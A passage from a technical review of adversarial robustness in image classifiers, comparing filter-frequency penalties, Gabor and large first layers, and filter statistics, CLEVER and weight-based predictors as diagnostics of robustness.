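| ResNet-20 | 91.29% → 90.54% | 30.92% → 44.42% | 10.78% → 29.14% |
| ResNet-9 | 94.29% → 93.09% | 53.04% → 56.89% | 37.49% → 44.80% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.38% → 89.18% | 54.05% → 59.68% | 45.51% → 53.50% |

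The penalty acts only during training and the finished network is an ordinary convolutional one, so attacks don't need to be adapted to this method. The gains were larger under AutoAttack than under PGD in all three architectures, so gradient masking does not explain them.

Lukasik and colleagues also reversed the penalty to suppress low frequencies instead. This is the best evidence here that filter frequency affects robustness. The table shows results for ResNet-20 with $\lambda=0.1$ under the same attacks.

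| Penalty on | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frequencies | 89.85% | 41.57% | 26.33% |
| Nothing | 91.04% | 30.37% | 10.72% |
| Low frequencies | 90.62% | 18.69% | 3.29% |

The figures for these networks differ slightly from those for the penalised networks in the first table because the two sets use different implementations of the method. The two penalised networks here differ by less than a percentage point in clean accuracy, but one is eight times as accurate under AutoAttack. If every penalty on the filters helped, for instance by keeping the weights small, both versions should have raised robustness.

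Most of the benefit comes from penalising the earliest layers. With $\lambda=0.05$, penalising only the first three layers of ResNet-20 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 10.72% to 22.82%, about three-quarters of the gain from penalising the first third of the network. Extending the penalty to all layers gave no further gain and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point.

The penalty improves robustness, but much less than adversarial training does. Lukasik and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on FGSM images without the penalty, and it kept 36.09% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best penalised network without adversarial training kept 29.14% at only 1/255. On ImageNet, the penalised networks had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack even at 1/255. Architecture also matters more than the penalty, since an unpenalised EfficientNet-B0 is more robust than a penalised ResNet-20.

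The penalty and adversarial training also affect accuracy on distorted images differently. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with noise, blur and other common distortions, the penalty raised ResNet-20's accuracy from 68.0% to 74.1%, whereas it was 67.0% with FGSM training. The penalty also does not imitate the thresholding filters common in the first layers of robust CIFAR networks, so it tests only whether low-frequency filters help.

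Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results. Lukasik and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using FGSM images with a budget of 8/255. The penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy from 36.09% to 36.47% in ResNet-20 and from 34.04% to 36.76% in EfficientNet-B0. Accuracy in ResNet-9 rose from 0% to 40.14%, but only because the network without the penalty had overfitted to the FGSM attack. The penalty can apparently prevent this overfitting, but that doesn't mean it makes a properly trained network more robust.

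On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 on images perturbed by one-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. Penalising the first third of the layers raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 22.06% to 24.32%, but penalising every layer lowered it to 19.94%. Each figure comes from a single run. If the difference is real, smoother filters help an adversarially trained network in its early layers but harm it in deeper ones. That would fit the survey's finding that robust CIFAR networks have fewer blur filters in their deep layers.

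### Fixed spatial filters

One version of Lukasik and colleagues' method fixes all the spatial filters throughout training. Each input channel passes through the nine cosine patterns, and the network learns only how to mix the results at each pixel. With fixed filters and no penalty, a ResNet-20 had 91.36% clean accuracy and 11.97% under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 91.29% and 10.78% for the ordinary network.

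Fixing the filters changes so little because the nine patterns can form any 3×3 filter. If a layer learns the weights $c_1,\dots,c_9$ for the patterns $V_1,\dots,V_9$, then for an input channel $x$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{9}c_i\,(V_i*x)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{9}c_iV_i\Big)*x,$$

where $*$ stands for convolution. The mixing step thus builds the filter that an ordinary layer would have learned. Smoothing or otherwise restricting the spatial filters of a layer limits what it computes only if the mixing weights cannot undo the restriction. In networks that separate spatial filtering from channel mixing, the shapes of the stored filters can therefore be a poor guide to what the layer does.

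### Gabor filters

A stricter approach allows only filters of a certain form. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to three of the first layers with filters that follow the Gabor formula:

$$G(x',y')=e^{-\sigma^2(x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2)}\cos(\lambda x'+\psi).$$

Here $x'$ and $y'$ are the coordinates after rotating the grid, $\lambda$ is the frequency of the stripes, $\psi$ is their position, $\gamma$ controls how elongated the patch is and $\sigma$ controls how quickly it fades from the centre. Training adjusts these numbers instead of the individual weights. The formula cannot produce the irregular weights seen in the edge filters of standard ImageNet networks, but it can produce high-frequency stripes.

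Pérez and colleagues trained the networks on ordinary images and attacked them with 200 steps of ℓ∞ PGD from ten random starting points. The table shows the standard network's accuracy before the arrow and the Gabor network's after it.

| Dataset and network | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 92.03% → 91.35% | 34.22% → 37.60% | 23.63% → 30.11% | 13.88% → 19.50% |
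| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 67.54% → 64.49% | 27.22% → 31.12% | 18.46% → 25.82% | 10.49% → 15.40% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 46.48% → 45.15% | 15.05% → 14.77% | 4.80% → 7.71% | 5.37% → 6.25% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 71.20% → 68.90% | not tested | 2.95% → 2.24% | 3.33% → 3.15% |

The large gains of six or seven points at 8/255 are doubtful because the standard networks look far too robust. RobustBench lists 0% accuracy under attack for a standard CIFAR-10 network at this budget, whereas the standard VGG16 here had 23.63%. The standard AlexNet was more accurate at 16/255 than at 8/255, even though the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked.

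The results for the adversarially trained networks make the figures even harder to believe. On CIFAR-100, a VGG16 trained adversarially at 8/255 had 18.49% accuracy at that budget, almost the same as the standard network and lower than the Gabor network, which was trained without attacks. Gradient masking is a likely explanation, and extra attack steps and restarts do not reliably overcome it. Pérez and colleagues did not use a gradient-free attack, so their results do not show whether Gabor filters make a network more robust or only harder for PGD to attack.

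Adding Gabor filters and the penalty described below made less difference to adversarially trained networks. At 8/255, accuracy rose from 41.95% to 44.02% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, from 19.24% to 22.15% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and by less than one percentage point for both networks on CIFAR-100. These results suggest that restricting the first layer to Gabor filters does not make adversarial training less effective.

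The same paper contains an accidental test of single-weight filters. Pérez and colleagues wanted to limit how much a Gabor layer can amplify a change in its input. They derived an upper bound on this amplification that shrinks as $\sigma$ grows, so they added a reward for large $\sigma$ to the training objective. A very large $\sigma$ makes the filter fade so fast that only its central weight remains. On MNIST, this happened to every first-layer filter of the small network LeNet.

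| MNIST budget | Standard | Gabor | Gabor with reward for large $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80.04% | 80.58% | 88.42% |
| 0.2 | 4.39% | 7.94% | 22.69% |
| 0.3 | 0.44% | 0.78% | 0.76% |

The single-weight filters helped at the two smaller budgets but not at 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has similar-looking filters, kept 89.3% accuracy at that budget. Thresholds probably account for part of the difference. The filters in Pérez and colleagues' design have no bias, so they copy a pixel without cutting off small values. A later step could supply a threshold, but training on clean images does little to set it at a value that would stop an attack.

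### A first layer with large filters and max pooling

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, changed the design of the first layer rather than the form of its filters. They enlarged the filters from 3×3 to 15×15, expecting large filters to average out noise as a blur does. They also increased the output channels from 16 to 256 in ResNet-20 and added max pooling, which replaces each value with the largest in the surrounding 5×5 window. They trained the networks on ordinary images. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 1/255.

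| Architecture | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.26% → 83.09% | 27.03% → 59.98% | 12.41% → 55.14% |
| VGG16 | 92.42% → 80.44% | 54.94% → 63.11% | 43.83% → 60.42% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.29% → 87.14% | 52.20% → 66.23% | 42.24% → 62.27% |

For ResNet-20, this is more than twice the gain from the frequency penalty, but clean accuracy falls by eight points instead of one. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, so the result is more credible than one based on PGD alone. However, it provides less evidence about filter shape. The design does not force a 15×15 filter to be smooth, and Suresh and colleagues describe the max pooling, which is not a filter, as crucial. They found that the new layer weakens the high frequencies of an attack, but that could be due to the filters, the pooling or both.

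Suresh and colleagues also claim to outperform adversarial training, but the comparison appears to mix two perturbation budgets. They list 36.47% accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained ResNet-20, a figure from Lukasik and colleagues, who measured it with a budget of 8/255. The 55.14% for the new first layer is for a budget of 1/255. An adversarially trained network would presumably do much better at 1/255.

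Suresh and colleagues' ImageNet comparison seems to have the same flaw. The new layer did not make a ResNet-50 robust by itself, so they added adversarial training. They report 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.32% for Lukasik and colleagues' network, but their result is apparently for perturbations of 1/255, their default, while the 24.32% is for 4/255.

### Steering networks through their training images

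Researchers can also change the images instead of the filters, so that a network learns to rely on certain frequencies. Shao and colleagues did this to explain why imitating the human brain makes networks more robust. They trained ResNet-18s to classify photographs from 50 ImageNet categories. Each brain-guided network was also trained to match the activity that the photographs evoked in one region of the human visual system. None of the networks had adversarial training.

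The guided networks resisted ℓ∞ PGD better than the unguided one, and the benefit grew as the guidance came from later visual regions. Networks guided by random signals, or by brain activity for other images, did not show the same improvement.

Shao and colleagues collected successful attacks at 4/255 to find out which frequencies the networks relied on. They measured how the perturbations' power was distributed across frequencies, in cycles per image, and correlated the change in each band, relative to the unguided network, with the gain in robustness.

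| Frequency band | Correlation with robustness (Spearman's ρ) |
|---|---|
| below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Robustness was thus correlated with more reliance on the lowest band and less on the highest, as in adversarially trained networks. But the correlation was strongest for the 28–56 band, which Shao and colleagues identify with the narrow band that people use to recognise objects, so it did not change steadily from the lowest band to the highest.

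Shao and colleagues then trained new, unguided networks to rely on these bands. An image's Fourier transform has an amplitude and a phase at each frequency, and the phases determine where edges and shapes appear. They kept all the amplitudes but scrambled the phases outside a chosen band, so that only this band still showed the object. They replaced 30% of the training images with these scrambled versions for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one, and trained five networks for each condition.

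Biasing networks towards low frequencies slightly improved their robustness or left it unchanged. Biasing them towards the human band reduced it, and the strong bias reduced it more than the weak one. Combining the human band with the lowest band also made networks less robust than ordinary training did. The attack spectra confirmed that the networks had come to rely more on the chosen bands. This shift was much larger in the networks biased towards low frequencies than in the guided networks, but the low-frequency networks became only modestly more robust.

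Shao and colleagues also scrambled one frequency band at a time and left the rest of the image intact. Scrambling the human band reduced robustness, but less than scrambling the frequencies below 3.5. The human band is therefore not especially important to a network's robustness, even though it correlates almost perfectly with it.

The published settings weaken the result for the human band. They centre the preserved band at $2^{4.5}$, or about 23 cycles per image, and preserve frequencies at half strength or more only between 16 and 32 cycles per image. This range barely overlaps the 28–56 band in which the correlation appeared. If the training images followed these settings, the experiment mostly steered the networks towards the octave below that band. The low-frequency result does not depend on these settings.

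Shao and colleagues conclude that the guided networks' use of frequencies is mainly a by-product of learning representations more like those of the brain. The frequencies a network uses do not determine what it extracts from them. In support, they found that the steered networks' responses to photographs were hardly more similar to human brain activity than those of ordinary networks.

The tests used PGD with budgets from 1/255 to 7/255 and no gradient-free attack. Scrambling affects only the training images, so the attacks needed no changes to account for it. The researchers acknowledge that changing a network's training images might not have the same effect as building a frequency preference into the network. Li and colleagues had obtained better robustness by putting a fixed blur in front of a network, but that gain is hard to interpret because such a layer also changes the gradients an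 attack uses.

### Cause or by-product

Lukasik and colleagues' experiment with a reversed penalty shows that low-frequency filters in the early layers can contribute to robustness. No experiment shows that these filters are enough for robustness at the usual perturbation budgets. Allen-Zhu and Li's network had robust early layers but no robust accuracy after clean training of the remaining layers, which is further evidence that such filters are not enough.

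The way layers combine can explain both results. If a smoother first layer halves the effect of a perturbation, the network can withstand one twice as large, provided that the later layers stay the same. But standard training does not penalise later layers for amplifying the faint patterns that remain, which still help to predict the label. Lukasik and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in a ResNet-20. When they penalised high frequencies in the first third of the network, the outputs of the later layers moved slightly towards higher frequencies. Adversarial training penalises such amplification in any layer.

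These experiments test whether robust-looking filters are enough to make a network robust, but provide little evidence about whether they are necessary. Combining adversarial training with the reversed penalty would test whether they are necessary. If the network became as robust as one trained adversarially without the penalty, even though the penalty kept low frequencies out of its early filters, the smoothness seen in other robust networks would be a by-product. If it were much less robust, smooth filters would be part of how adversarial training works.

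Robust CIFAR networks have more diverse deep filters, but no experiment has even tested whether this diversity is sufficient for robustness. The experiments on filters all either changed the early layers or pushed every layer towards low frequencies. A comparable test would reward varied filters in the deep layers during standard training and then measure robustness with AutoAttack.

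## Whether filter statistics can diagnose robustness

Measuring a network's filters takes seconds, whereas one of AutoAttack's four attacks alone can query the network 5,000 times per image. A filter statistic that revealed robustness would therefore be useful even if the filters did nothing to cause it. How good the statistic must be depends on its use:

| Use | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
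|---|---|---|
| Tell a robust network from a standard one with the same architecture | A rule that correctly sorts networks that played no part in choosing it | Differences between groups |
| Rank robust networks by robust accuracy | A strong rank correlation with AutoAttack results on new networks, beyond what clean accuracy and size predict | Apparently none |
| Certify an unknown network | A proof, or a low error rate on networks built to fool the statistic | None, and simple constructions defeat the existing statistics |

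Gavrikov and Keuper's 2022 survey is relevant only to the first use, and even there, a difference between groups does not guarantee that a cut-off can sort individual networks. For instance, near-zero filters were rare in robust CIFAR networks, but they were also rare in some standard ones. On ImageNet, the filter shapes of the two groups hardly differed, and choosing by total variation would have picked the wrong network in Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 pair.

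The single-pixel colour sums in the first layer look more promising, since almost all the survey's robust CIFAR networks had many of them, but they are at best a sign of ℓ∞ adversarial training, not of robustness itself. Pérez and colleagues' LeNet had only single-weight filters in its first layer and still scored just 0.76% at the full MNIST budget. In Maini and colleagues' networks, the number of these filters was not consistently related to accuracy.

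### Is filter quality necessary or sufficient?

In the survey, Gavrikov and Keuper write that better filter quality should in theory be "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" for robustness. By quality they mean few near-zero filters, a variance entropy away from both ends of its scale, and high orthogonality. If they are right, every robust network has high-quality filters, but a network with high-quality filters isn't necessarily robust.

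High-quality filters do not guarantee robustness. The filters of standard ImageNet networks score very well on all three quality measures, yet Chen and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 kept only 0.35% accuracy under PGD attack. Gavrikov and Keuper draw the same conclusion from standard ImageNet networks.

More diverse filters did not come with greater robustness in a CIFAR-10 experiment from *The Power of Linear Combinations* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023). The experiment used ResNet-20s whose spatial filters stayed at their random starting values. A 1×1 layer after each spatial layer learned to mix the random filters into new ones, and an expansion factor set how many random filters it could draw on. At factors of 16 and 32, the mixed filters were more diverse than those of an ordinary ResNet-20 and clean accuracy was similar, but accuracy under a weak FGSM attack (1/255) was slightly lower.

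Ranking the networks in this series by filter diversity, measured as variance entropy, would also have put the least robust ones first. As the expansion factor rose, the filters became less diverse, while accuracy under attack increased and eventually passed that of the ordinary network. This does not contradict the survey, because the filters started out close to random, which Gavrikov and Keuper also count as degenerate. Clean accuracy rose over much of the series too, which could account for part of the gain under attack.

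The robust MNIST networks are the clearest evidence that a network can be robust even when most of its filters are not useful. About nine-tenths of the filters in both their convolution layers contributed nothing useful, yet the tested network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest PGD attack.

One could restrict the claim to deep layers of networks for photographs, since the survey lists first layers as an exception to the low share of near-zero filters. Even this narrower claim lacks a direct test. The survey does not give separate figures for its pruned networks, which would show how many near-zero filters a robust CIFAR network can have.

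Robustness does not strictly require high filter quality on any dataset. If a robust network is given extra channels whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, its predictions and robustness stay the same, but its share of near-zero filters can be made arbitrarily high. High filter quality is therefore at most something that adversarial training tends to produce.

### Different weights, same predictions

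The added channels are one example of a general problem, which is that many sets of weights compute the same function. Halving all of a layer's weights and compensating in the next layer changes total variation but none of the three quality measures. Rescaling the channels separately can change those measures too.

Suppose a first layer has one input channel and 32 filters, each with a largest weight of 0.5, so none is near zero. Multiplying one filter and its bias by 200, then dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by 200, leaves the network's output the same because ReLU passes the factor through unchanged. But the largest weight in the layer is now 100, which raises the near-zero threshold to 1, so the other 31 filters, or 97%, count as near zero. Without any retraining, the layer has a larger share of near-zero filters than the first layer of the robust MNIST networks.

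Variance entropy changes too. If the survey's method did not first discard the 31 small filters, the enlarged filter would account for almost all the variance and push the entropy close to 0. Orthogonality stays the same in this layer because the formula scales every filterbank to length 1. It can change in the next layer, where every filterbank's weights on one input channel are now much smaller. The divergence between filter shapes is calculated on rescaled filters, but the near-zero ones are removed before rescaling, so it would leave out 31 of the 32.

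Batch normalization can create the same ambiguity without any deliberate rescaling. In a finished network, it multiplies each output channel by a fixed factor, which can be folded into the filterbank:

$$\tilde W_j=\frac{\gamma_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\eta}}\,W_j.$$

Here $W_j$ is the filterbank of channel $j$, $\gamma_j$ is a learned scale, $\sigma_j^2$ is the channel's variance recorded during training, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant. The factor differs between channels, so a filter that is near zero before folding may not be afterward. The survey's formulas use the unfolded weights, although the network applies the folded ones to its input.

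Channel mixing causes a different problem, because the stored filters may not be the ones the network ends up applying. A 1×1 layer can combine stored filters into new ones, like the mixing step in Lukasik and colleagues' networks with fixed cosine patterns, and with enough random filters it can produce almost any filter. When Gavrikov and Keuper froze the spatial filters of common architectures at random values, the networks with 1×1 layers after the spatial layers, such as ResNet-50, lost only 1.6 to 1.9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the others lost at least 16. The spatial layers of the frozen ResNet-50 would count as untrained by the survey's measures, although the network is nearly as accurate as a fully trained one.

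One can combine the two layers before measuring if nothing separates them. But in a ResNet-50, normalization and a ReLU come between them, and the ReLU prevents an exact combination.

Someone who knows which statistic is used can also make a non-robust network match it. They can add pairs of channels to a standard network, giving both channels in a pair the same filters and bias but opposite weights in the next layer. The two contributions cancel for every image, so the network behaves as before. The new filters can be copied from a robust network, and with enough pairs they dominate every statistic. Checking the network's width would reveal the added channels, but it would not detect a network trained from the start to have the desired statistics. Lukasik and colleagues showed that such training is possible by using a frequency penalty on ImageNet networks. The networks learned the low-frequency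 early filters associated with robustness but still had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Scores that use images and gradients

Other scores also avoid running an attack but are based on how the network responds to images. The best known is CLEVER, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). It estimates how much an image must change before the network's prediction changes.

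Let $f_c(x)$ be the score of the predicted class and $f_j(x)$ that of a rival class. If their difference is 2 and cannot shrink faster than 8 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the image by at least $2/8=0.25$. The fastest possible change, $L$, is the largest dual norm of the difference's gradient within some radius $R$ of the image. Finding it exactly is infeasible for a large network, so CLEVER samples the gradient at random points. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 points, keeps the largest value from each batch and fits an extreme-value distribution to these 500 maxima. The upper end of that distribution is the estimate $\hat L$, and the score is

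$$\min\left(\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\hat L},\,R\right).$$

This takes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class, so avoiding an attack does not make the score cheap.

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the smallest perturbations that attacks found on 11 networks, none of them adversarially trained. The scores mostly rose and fell with the attack results. Among four MNIST networks, however, the plain convolutional one had the lowest ℓ2 score (0.721), even though the stronger ℓ2 attack needed a larger average perturbation to fool it (1.500) than to fool two of the other three.

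CLEVER is meant to estimate a lower bound on the size of a successful attack, so no successful attack should be smaller than its estimate. For ℓ2 attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the estimate was too high on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small.

Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that the error can also be large. He put a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding every pixel value to one of about 255 levels. This hardly changes the images or predictions, but the function is flat between steps, so the sampled gradients are all zero and CLEVER rates a vulnerable network as highly robust. CLEVER estimates a bound without proving it, and the user can't tell from the result that the estimate is wrong.

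*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that the CLEVER score is less exposed to other kinds of gradient masking because it uses the raw class scores and samples many points around each image. The paper acknowledges that layers without a usable gradient remain a concern and treats them separately. Filter statistics avoid this weakness because they do not use gradients, and a staircase function applied to the input does not change the filters. But they miss any vulnerability that depends on how the layers work together.

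Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, addressed the rescaling problem. Their robustness score is the inverse of the largest change that a perturbation within the budget can cause in a network's output probabilities. Enlarging the weights can change those probabilities without changing any decision, so they divide the class scores by the largest absolute score before computing the probabilities. On MNIST, the robustness score of a LeNet rose from 93.8 without a defence to 958.4 with PGD training, while accuracy under PGD rose from 2.8% to 92.3%. However, they find the largest change by gradient ascent on the image, which is an attack and can fail for the same reasons as other attacks.

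A network's own margin, the gap between its two highest class scores, takes much less computation. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) used Kendall's τ to test whether images with small margins are also the easiest to attack. Kendall's τ is the share of image pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Among the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks listed, τ ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 and did not depend on robust accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10 with 63.89% robust accuracy had a τ of 0.43, while a ResNet-18 with 40.21% had the highest, 0.72. The margin therefore identifies vulnerable images well in some networks and poorly in others, and it does not rank the networks by robustness.

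*ROBY* (2020) ranks networks by robustness using their decision boundaries rather than filter statistics. Its scores correlated with the success rate of PGD attacks, but only among networks with similar accuracy and the same training settings.

### Predicting robustness from weights

Unlike CLEVER, weight-space learning uses only the weights. Researchers train a collection of networks, called a model zoo, measure some property of each network, and fit a second model that predicts the property from the weights.

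Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) ran the closest existing test in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*. They trained 1,600 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, took five checkpoints of each from different stages of training, and predicted each checkpoint's error on images with noise, blur and other common distortions. They kept all checkpoints of a network in the same data split, so the test networks were not in the predictor's training data.

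Simple statistics of each layer's weights did almost as well as the best of the much more elaborate predictors, reaching a τ of 0.864 compared with 0.870. A τ of 0.864 means that they put about 93% of pairs in the right order. With only a tenth of the training data, the simple statistics did best, at 0.847.

This shows that weights contain some information about a network's robustness, but probably not the kind of robustness at issue here. The zoo contains no adversarially trained networks, so all its networks would presumably score close to zero under AutoAttack at the usual budget. The networks differ only in learning rate, weight decay and random seed. Weight decay directly affects the size of the weights, so a predictor could pick up the training settings rather than anything specific to robustness. The error on distorted images also includes mistakes that a network would make on clean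 ones. The same statistics predicted clean accuracy with a τ of 0.837, so much of the predictor's success may come from distinguishing good classifiers from poor ones.

A second experiment by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues is a better comparison for the task of telling robust networks from standard ones. They trained ResNet-18s with backdoors, which make a network give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. They paired each with a clean network that had the same training settings and random seed, so only the training images differed. For all three types of backdoor, the layer statistics separated backdoored from clean networks almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.986 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Adversarial training also changes the training images, and it visibly alters filters. A similar detector would therefore probably work for adversarially trained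 CIFAR networks if they were matched as closely with standard ones.

No published study appears to have tested variance entropy, orthogonality or any other filter statistic as a predictor of adversarial robustness on held-out networks. Simple regressions on weight statistics did partly predict other properties of unseen ResNet-18s, their performance and the shape of their loss, in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025). *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) reports that a predictor can learn from arbitrary networks downloaded from Hugging Face, a public repository, without a collection built for the purpose, which would help with unknown networks.

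Weights can provide a guarantee by another route. Multiplying the maximum amplification of each layer gives an upper limit on how strongly the whole network can amplify a perturbation. Rescaling one layer and compensating in the next leaves the product unchanged. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues computed a version of this product for their ResNet-18s, with batch normalization folded in, and the values had a standard deviation of about 1.2 million. (Theirs is an approximation, not a certified limit.)

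Limits of that size on how much a network can amplify a perturbation are useless in practice. If the limit were a million and an image had a margin of 10, the guarantee would cover ℓ2 perturbations up to $10/(\sqrt2\times10^6)$, or about 0.000007, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. Calculating even this weak guarantee requires the margin, which depends on the image as well as the weights.

### A test on held-out networks

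Gavrikov and Keuper have published the survey's filters as a dataset, so a first test of whether filter statistics can distinguish robust from standard networks needs no new training. One could choose a classification rule using 12 of the 13 architectures, apply it to the remaining one, and repeat this for each architecture. Folding batch normalization into the filters would also require the networks themselves, many of which RobustBench provides.

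A convincing test would need more standard networks than the survey has, because a rule that separates the survey's robust and standard networks by their filters might only detect extra training data or a different weight decay. Several standard networks per architecture, with varied weight decay and the same extra images as the robust ones, would rule this out. To check that the rule detects robustness and not just adversarial training, the test should also include adversarially trained networks that are not robust, such as Lukasik and colleagues' ResNet-9, which overfitted to FGSM and scored 0% under AutoAttack.

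The robust networks added to RobustBench since the 2022 survey would be a suitable test of whether filter statistics can rank networks by robustness, because nobody could have chosen the statistics to fit them. The comparison should stay within one architecture and threat model, since width alone affects orthogonality. The statistics should also predict AutoAttack accuracy better than clean accuracy does. The test needs a fair number of networks. With only ten, a statistic unrelated to robustness would still give values of τ with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a τ of 0.4 could easily be chance.
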